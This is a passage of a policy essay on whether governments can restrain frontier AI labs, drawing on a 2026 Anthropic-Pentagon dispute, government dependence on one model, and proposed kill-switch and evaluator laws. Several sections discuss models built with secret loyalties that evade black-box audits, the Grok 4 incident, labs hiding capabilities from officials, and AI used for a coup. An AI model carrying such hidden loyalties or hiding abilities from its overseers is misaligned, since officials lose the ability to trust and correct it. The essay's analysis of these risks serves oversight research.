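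The supply chain designation was a slower and less certain way to put pressure on Anthropic. In court, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic, which had a reason to emphasize the harm because it had to convince a judge of it. After Lin's injunction, the measures that reached furthest beyond the military had no legal force.

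Officials also still wanted Anthropic's best model. In April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office began preparing rules to let other agencies use it. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur. It also suggests that officials wanted to discipline the company without losing its technology, which limits how much pressure they can put on it.

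### The stock offering

On November 19 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, up from $965 billion in May, which was after the Pentagon's designation but before the June shutdown. The two disputes may have hurt Anthropic, but they did not stop it from growing or raising money.

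The offering is weaker evidence that the government lacked the power to do worse. American regulators must approve the paperwork for a listing, and they let this one go ahead, whereas China's government stopped Ant Group's listing two days before trading was due to start. Anthropic had also made peace with the administration by then. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that the planned offering gave the company a reason to cooperate, because investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at any time. Going public may therefore have made Anthropic easier to influence, at least until it had raised the money.

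### A dispute in the open

Anthropic did not outmaneuver the government. It kept its two restrictions, but officials knew exactly what it was refusing and could buy AI elsewhere. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. Hegseth's position would have been much weaker if Anthropic had been the only company with a capable model.

The company also never tried to deceive officials or defy a court. It published its refusal, challenged the designation through lawsuits and obeyed the June order. Its conduct is therefore good evidence about whether the state can control a cooperative lab and is willing to act against it, but almost no evidence about whether the state would notice a lab that was hiding something. A company planning to outmaneuver its government would have strong reasons not to announce its limits on television or release its most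 important model.

Officials also might not act as quickly against a lab they liked. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel it from the Pentagon. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The White House might have phoned a lab it was on better terms with and given it more time.

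## Why a government might not use its leverage

The June 2026 order against Anthropic also hurt the government. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, lost access to Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency could manage without one model for a couple of weeks, but officials might have hesitated if the order had switched off most of the country's cyber defense.

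The case for the state assumes that officials who notice a threat will act on it. Roughly speaking, they have good reason to act if

**p × L > C**

where p is how likely they think it is that the company is a real threat, L is the harm it would do if they left it alone, and C is the harm from stopping it. Suppose L is $2 trillion and C is $200 billion. Officials should then act once they consider the threat more than 10% likely. If the country comes to depend on the company and C rises to $1 trillion, they need to be more than 50% sure, and a company that hides its abilities may keep them from ever being that sure.

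### How an agency comes to depend on one model

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the military's dependence on AI companies to decades of privatizing its weapons and technology. The government's use of AI has also grown quickly. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from 254 to 657 in the year to August 2023, and that 64% of federal employees now use AI at least several times a week.

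A government comes to depend on one model gradually. A model needs approval to run on classified networks, and Claude got this first. In February 2026 the military still used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only on unclassified systems. Staff then build other software around the approved model. Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence analysis and targeting, used workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). People also lose the habit of working without the model. After the ban, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

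Officials knew beforehand that replacing Claude would be hard. One conceded that rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in March it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products that US forces were using in Iran. The head of a contracting firm told reporters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some military staff deliberately worked slowly on the replacement, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline.

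The replacement went faster than the contractor had predicted. On September 10, Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That schedule was only slightly later than the 180-day order required. Michael had an incentive to make the change sound easy, and in October Toh and Mullins still thought it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, but blamed the government's platform, which didn't allow users to build agents, more than the models on it.

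The military replaced its main AI supplier in about seven months, when several rivals had comparable models. That delay is tolerable in a contract dispute but would be far too long in an emergency, because at METR's estimated pace, the length of the tasks AI can do nearly quadruples in that time.

Cyber defense may be the first area where a government can't switch to another company's model. The second-best model may not be good enough if it misses flaws that an attacker's model finds. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, had no access to Anthropic's Mythos in April. By July it was using the model to search government software for flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside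 the NSA, which was using Mythos to attack foreign networks (Ferreira, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, 2026). An agency that needs a company's engineers as well as its model has even more to lose from a raid on the company. If no rival had a comparable model, the government would be close to the situation Cotra warns about, in which the state relies on one company for its protection.

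### Companies too important to hurt

Political scientists use the term structural power for the power that companies have even if they never lobby anyone. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, described it in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and the essay *The Market as Prison* (1982). Governments in market economies leave most investment and hiring to private companies. If a new policy lowers the profits that companies expect, they invest less and hire fewer people, though not necessarily as a punishment. Voters blame the government for the lost jobs, so officials learn to avoid such policies.

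AI companies have a lot of leverage too, because closing one could hurt the economy. If the government closed Anthropic, shareholders would lose an investment worth well over a trillion dollars, and developers might abandon half-built data centers. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. He added that other industries would probably have grown more without the AI boom, so the economy depended on AI less than the figure implies.

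Falling markets can make even a determined president back down. On April 2, 2025, Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. A week later, after stock and government bond prices had fallen sharply, he suspended most of the increases and said that people had been getting "yippy".

But Lindblom's argument applies better to an industry than to a single company. If the government closed one of several similar labs, the others would take over its customers and rent its chips. A fall in share prices also doesn't necessarily cause a recession. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27, 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek alarmed investors, but the United States did not go into recession.

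A company's structural power also depends on whether it can do without its home country. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the American and British bank rescues of 2008. American officials could press even healthy banks into accepting government capital because those banks could not risk defying regulators in their main market. In Britain, HSBC could refuse because it earned most of its money elsewhere. An American lab with most of its chips and staff in the United States is more like the American banks.

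If a government knows all the facts and decides that stopping a lab would do too much harm, the lab has not necessarily outmaneuvered it. The lab has outmaneuvered the government if it created dependence on itself in order to leave the government unable to act, or if it misled officials about the harm a shutdown would do.

### The fear of losing to China

Hegseth wanted the military to adopt AI faster than adversaries such as China, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A company can use this ambition to argue that the government should leave it alone. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, brought notes to a Senate hearing in April 2018 in case anyone proposed breaking up the company. A photograph of them showed his planned answer, which was that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

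A government that fears falling behind China has more reason not to close an AI lab the further that lab is ahead of its domestic rivals. Suppose the leading American lab is 12 months ahead of China's best. If a second American lab is 11 months ahead of China, closing the first would shorten the country's lead by one month. If the second lab is only three months ahead, closing the first would shorten it by nine. The government therefore has the most reason to hold back when one lab is far ahead of the others, which is also when that lab could do it the most harm.

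However, a company's lead isn't necessarily its country's. If a lab hides its best model from the state, the state can't use that model against China anyway. Officials could also replace the managers and keep the computers running if enough engineers stayed. And fear of China can be a reason for a government to use its leverage. The Commerce Department justified the June order partly by the risk that Chinese military intelligence would use Anthropic's models.

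China's leaders also have reason to hold back. In February 2025, four years after the crackdown on Ant and Alibaba, Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder to a meeting of business leaders and encouraged private companies to grow. The government still had all its power over these companies, but it needed them for growth and to compete with the United States in technology.

### A government that disagrees with itself

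TikTok shows how a company can survive after most of a government has decided against it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the ban was due to start. Trump took office on January 20 and told the Justice Department not to enforce it, then kept extending the deadline until a deal closed a year later. TikTok had about 170 million American users, and Trump credited it with helping him win young voters. If a popular foreign-owned app could be spared like this, a popular American lab presumably could be too.

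The executive branch was also divided over Anthropic. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was defending its ban in court, the White House was negotiating to use Mythos in other parts of the government (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). By June, agencies were asking for the model, but the White House still had not told them whether they could have it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, 2026). Agencies do different work and some needed Mythos more than others, so Anthropic did not have to create these divisions.

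A lab that wanted to avoid new restrictions would need only one ally with the power to block them. The House, the Senate and the president can each stop a bill, though Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A judge can suspend an order. A governor who wants a data center's jobs and tax revenue might also lobby Washington on the lab's behalf.

Divided government also makes it harder for a company to win over everyone who could act against it, since a company that befriends the president may still face a hostile state prosecutor. In October 2025 OpenAI had to accept conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could restructure, although the federal government had imposed none. But state prosecutors can't do much about a military threat, so divided government helps more with ordinary misconduct than with the most extreme cases.

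### AI that serves its maker

A lab's own model might advise officials on whether to act against the lab. If the model were secretly loyal to the lab, it could mislead them without writing anything false, for example by playing down the danger in a threat assessment.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a July 2025 incident that came close to a secret loyalty. Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions, which users noticed because Grok displayed its searches. xAI called the behavior an unintended result of the model being able to identify its maker. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny may be enough to deal with loyalties that a company admits to, but that hidden ones require technical defenses.

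To test such defenses, researchers build models with hidden aims and see whether auditors can detect those aims. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. The models otherwise behaved like normal assistants. Auditors who could only converse with the models found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about, and even then none of the fixed tests succeeded more than 17% of the time. An AI that screened the training data picked out the harmful examples, but less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data.

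In a 2025 exercise that Lamerton and Roger describe, asking a model directly about its hidden aim also failed, but methods that examined the model's internal workings could find it. The research so far suggests that a government can't rely on questioning a finished model and has a better chance if it can inspect the model's internals and training data. But a lab that had built in the loyalty on purpose would control both and could hand over a falsified record. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that innocent-looking data can pass on hidden traits.

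These experiments used models much smaller than the best ones, and the loyalty was very narrow. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models could not yet scheme for someone across many situations, but might soon be able to. A lab would also have trouble hiding the work from its own engineers. Forethought worries that once AI has replaced those engineers, a chief executive could tell the AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on to its successor without any other human knowing.

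### What a government can fall back on

The most direct way for a government to avoid depending on one supplier is to buy from several. Michael said the Pentagon's being "solely reliant on one model" was a mistake, and would have been one even without the dispute. Competition also weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Three other large labs were negotiating with the Pentagon in February, and by April generals were also calling small AI start-ups, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). But competition can't protect a government from a lab that is far ahead of the others, or from a demand that all the labs make together.

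A state could also build its own AI capacity. The US government is far from being able to train a frontier model. Its supercomputer El Capitan, which became the world's fastest in 2024, draws about 30 megawatts, less than 1% of Anthropic's expected capacity in 2026. Testing other people's models takes far less computing power, and the Commerce Department reportedly tested Mythos in the spring. But the government has not invested consistently in the expertise needed for testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had spent the previous year reducing CISA's capacity.

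Governments will sometimes accept great economic harm. China's crackdown on its technology companies cut their market value by more than $1 trillion. In the spring of 2020, American governors closed businesses to slow the spread of Covid-19, and the country lost more than 20 million jobs in April alone. A senior Pentagon official predicted that removing Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass", but said the department would punish Anthropic for forcing its hand (Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026)).

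These cases show that a government will sometimes damage its own economy to control a company or prevent a disaster. They are weaker evidence about how it would respond to a hidden AI project. By April 2020, many Covid patients were dying in hospitals, so governors did not have to persuade people that the danger was real. A president who wanted to close a popular lab because of what an unreleased model might do would have much less evidence to show the public.

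### When the two sides join forces

A company and a government can settle a dispute on terms that give each something it wants. After the June order, Anthropic promised to develop standards for future releases, according to GovConWire. The government got the use of Mythos and a say in who else could have it, and in return Anthropic could sell its models again. At one point the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*.

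A partnership between an AI company and an agency like the NSA can make the public safer, because officials learn about dangerous abilities early. It can also give both partners a reason to keep those abilities secret. If the NSA uses a model to break into foreign networks, it won't want the public or Congress to know how good the model is. The company would then be hiding nothing from the NSA, but the rest of the government might know as little as before.

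Public ownership goes further. In April 2025 the British Parliament met on a Saturday and that day passed a law letting ministers take control of a Scunthorpe steelworks whose Chinese owner planned to shut down the blast furnaces. The British government acted about as fast as Truman had in 1952, but with the legislature's approval. A state could take over a lab in the same way, but it would need the researchers to stay. It could also buy part of a company, as the US government did in August 2025 when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A stake would give the government some influence, but the government would also lose money if it later had to shut the company down.

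Full government ownership of a lab would remove the risk that its private owners defy the state, but it would also give a few officials exclusive access to the lab's AI. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

Officials could use a company's AI to keep themselves in power, because it might obey orders that soldiers and civil servants would refuse. Forethought imagines a popular president who installs AI systems throughout the executive branch and requires them to put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on whether an order is legal. If the president also replaced soldiers with robots, a coup would need hardly any human support. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

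In that case the company would not need to outmaneuver the president, and might be a willing supplier. The state's power over the company would make matters worse, because the president could force a reluctant lab to help by threatening a shutdown or an arrest. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance was partly about this problem. A person could believe that Anthropic had no right to set limits on the military and still want another institution, such as Congress or the courts, to be able to set them.

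## Proposals for keeping governments able to act

Most proposals for restraining AI companies target one of the advantages that might let a company outmaneuver its government, such as an exclusive lead, the ability to hide that lead, or speed. Nearly all would also give officials more power, which they could misuse.

### Making companies share their best models

Cotra proposes requiring a company to sell any model it uses internally. The rule is aimed directly at the company's exclusive lead, since a government agency or a rival could buy any model the company's own researchers could use. Cotra is less keen on trying to keep several labs equally capable, because a tighter race would leave each lab less time to make its AI safe and the balance would be hard to achieve.

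A lab could get around the rule by charging a price nobody would pay, or by setting aside too few chips to serve its customers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a requirement that would address the second problem. A lab would have to devote a minimum share of its compute to outside customers, 70% in the paper's example. Another 25% would go to safety research, and the lab would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that research. Auditors inside the company would check the split.

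That would leave 5% for everything else, including any secret research. Automated researchers and their experiments run on the same chips, so the rule would restrict both. In Cotra's square-root model, a fully automated lab that had to cut both to a tenth would make discoveries a tenth as fast. The auditors would also have to check who the customers were, because a lab could sell its capacity to a friendly company that did the research for it.

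Forced sales could spread dangerous models. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to either sell the early version of Mythos or stop using it, even though it considered that version too dangerous to release widely. Safeguards would reduce the risk only partly, as Amazon showed when it bypassed Fable's.

This is a strong objection to selling every model to the public, but a much weaker one to sharing models with a few public bodies. A lab could give Congress, the courts and several agencies the same access as its own staff. If no single official could cut off the others' access, this arrangement would also protect against an alliance between the company and the president. But each additional user would make theft or leaks more likely, and Congress would need staff who knew how to use the models.

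### Seeing inside the lab

Several of the 23 recommendations in IFP's August 2026 report would make it harder for labs to conceal what they are doing. IFP wants labs to publish how far they have automated their research. It wants Congress to require them to disclose how they manage the risks, report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. It also proposes building a "fully verifiable" data center, which might let outsiders confirm what a company uses its chips for.

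The report proposes that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year. Anthropic spends more than that on compute and infrastructure a day. CAISI would advise senior officials directly, so its warnings would pass through fewer offices.

Placing resident evaluators inside AI companies has powerful supporters. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law to include such evaluators, some of whom Anthropic has already invited in. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Today's resident evaluators need a company's invitation, but the proposed SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies without one,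 to test models before they are deployed even internally.

Evaluators may go easy on a lab that pays them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

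An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid the auditors from a central fund. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. A government could assign AI evaluators the same way and charge the labs a fee to cover the cost.

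Government evaluators could still hope for a job at the lab they evaluate. American law bars a bank's senior examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave the government. A similar rule for AI evaluators would deter some good candidates, because a year away from frontier research is a long time.

Congress can also subpoena a company's records without passing a new law. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that may have reached China through a customer. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Hashim and colleagues thought subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely, and they expect many more subpoenas once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Committees usually issue subpoenas after someone becomes suspicious, so subpoenas are better for investigating known problems than for discovering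 hidden ones.

### Training AI to obey the law

To prevent secret loyalties, Cotra would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise, and a third party would check compliance.

A model trained this way should refuse to help with a coup or to sabotage a police computer. It could still help the company outmaneuver the government in most of the milder ways, because delay, silence about an internal model and well-timed lawsuits are often legal. The law can also be unclear. In 2026 two federal courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and a model would have had to decide which orders to follow while the dispute continued.

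Checking is the hardest part because auditors would have to inspect the training data and monitor who could change it. This would be expensive and would expose the lab's most valuable secrets to more people.

### Emergency powers

In June 2026 the government stopped Anthropic's models with an export law that may not have covered them. With a law written for AI emergencies, officials would not have to spend time looking for a legal basis, and judges would know what to check afterwards.

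California may pass one first. *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) describes a September order in which Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to shut down dangerous models and place independent verifiers inside labs. The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement.

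On November 23 Newsom said that a bill was ready and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the state could use its "kill switch" when an AI system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. The second condition protects companies from hasty orders, but a company could stall by insisting that it had the problem under control. California's police also can't enter a data center in Indiana, so the state would have to rely on orders to managers in California or on help from other states.

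Members of Congress proposed similar powers in a bipartisan bill in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that could cause "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors were responding to the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Baeza Garcia (2026) notes in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the government could restrict a model instead of shutting it down.

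Lawmakers wrote that bill within days, but passing one takes much longer. The history of the FRONTIER Act is typical:

- **June:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).
- **July:** Obernolte introduced the bill, with audits, incident reports and stricter duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).
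- **August:** Another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, tried to add rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).
- **September:** Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).
- **December:** Trahan had a revised version that no longer overrode stronger state laws, but Obernolte had not formally joined it.

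The revised FRONTIER Act is now one of three serious federal proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table shows how they differed on December 4, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Two House Democrats and a Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Trahan |
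| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside labs | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main requirement | Meet government standards before internal or external use | Get approval before release | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of research | Yes | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to stop a company from outmaneuvering the government, because it covers models that a lab never releases. CAISI could limit how fast a lab's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also add civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately,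 but most other rules would take effect only after 18 months. By then, AI would be able to do tasks about 32 times as long as it can today if the trend measured by METR continued.

A company can also try to write the law that gives the government emergency powers. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Like SB 53, the bill would not cover a model that gave its owner power over officials without hurting anyone.

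Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic replied that the draft contained proposals it had been advocating to lawmakers since June. In November Amodei went further and called for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers can read the draft and reject it, so proposing it is lobbying rather than outmaneuvering the government.

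### State control and public ownership

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes government control of AI companies. He argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that officials would end up choosing which firms and technologies to support, which would weaken competition and threaten free speech. He also objects to partial public ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake in large AI companies and the Trump administration's early talks with labs about shares or profits. Thierer accepts broadly applied taxes and regulations, so his argument is much weaker against incident reporting than against public ownership.

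The events of 2026 give some support to Thierer's worry about abuse. A federal judge found that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and the same officials could have used a kill switch against a critic. Supporters of regulation see this danger too. Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit how much risk each company may create, but they admit that judgments about risk are more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government than simple limits on compute are. IFP tried to avoid proposing any regulatory system that officials would be likely to misuse.

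One safeguard would be to make shutdown orders expire quickly. A restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days. A shutdown order could work the same way, so that officials could act first but would soon have to show a judge their evidence.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the state should use the Defense Production Act to take full control of the AI companies without compensation. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and treats its control as a question of sovereignty. He also argues that people outside the labs can't tell whether the companies are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating to attract investors.

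Ackerman's plan would face serious legal obstacles. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and investors have valued Anthropic alone at well over a trillion dollars. The Defense Production Act's original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law, and the courts might still require compensation.

Public ownership would deal with concealment better than any other proposal, because the managers would work for the government. But a few officials could then misuse the AI. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thinks partial or full nationalization is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worries that the executive branch could then decide what values the AI has. Ackerman is right that the public can't see enough of what labs do, but resident evaluators would fix much of this with less risk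 of abuse. If the government did take over a lab, Congress and the courts would need their own access to its models.

### If research ran ten times faster

At ten times the current pace, the length of tasks that AI can do would double about every 11 days. A project that takes a year today would take just over five weeks.

Quarterly reports would be nearly useless at that speed, because the length of tasks AI can complete could double eight times between reports. Subpoenas would also be too slow. Anthropic's draft bill would give evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. That would still be fast enough if they tested models continuously, but not if they audited them once a year.

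The emergency powers could work if someone inside the lab raised the alarm. If AI progress were about ten times as fast as today, the three days that officials took to stop Fable would allow a month's worth of progress at today's pace. That delay would be tolerable, but if nobody noticed the danger for three months, it might be too late to use a kill switch.

Rules that make a lab wait for permission would work best if the lab's research sped up. If evaluators had to approve each model before the lab could use it internally, faster research would leave more models waiting for approval but would not let the lab get ahead of the evaluators. The lab would then press officials to shorten the tests, or present a new model as a small update to an approved one.

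Limits on compute would also keep working, because a lab can't make its own chips by doing research faster. Lifland and colleagues suggest another rule that would become stricter as research sped up. A lab could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. If research had been running ten times faster for those nine months, the permitted model would be behind the newest one by seven and a half years of progress at today's pace, so the rule would slow research sharply.

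Cotra's sales rule would work less well. Agencies could buy the newest model on the day the lab began using it, but the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. Agencies would benefit only if they already had secure systems that could switch models within days. Checking for secret loyalties would also be harder, because auditors would have to inspect a new generation of models every few weeks. They would probably need AI's help, and that AI could also have a secret loyalty.

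None of these rules would help much if Congress passed them only after research had sped up. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait would then allow as much progress as 15 years at today's pace.
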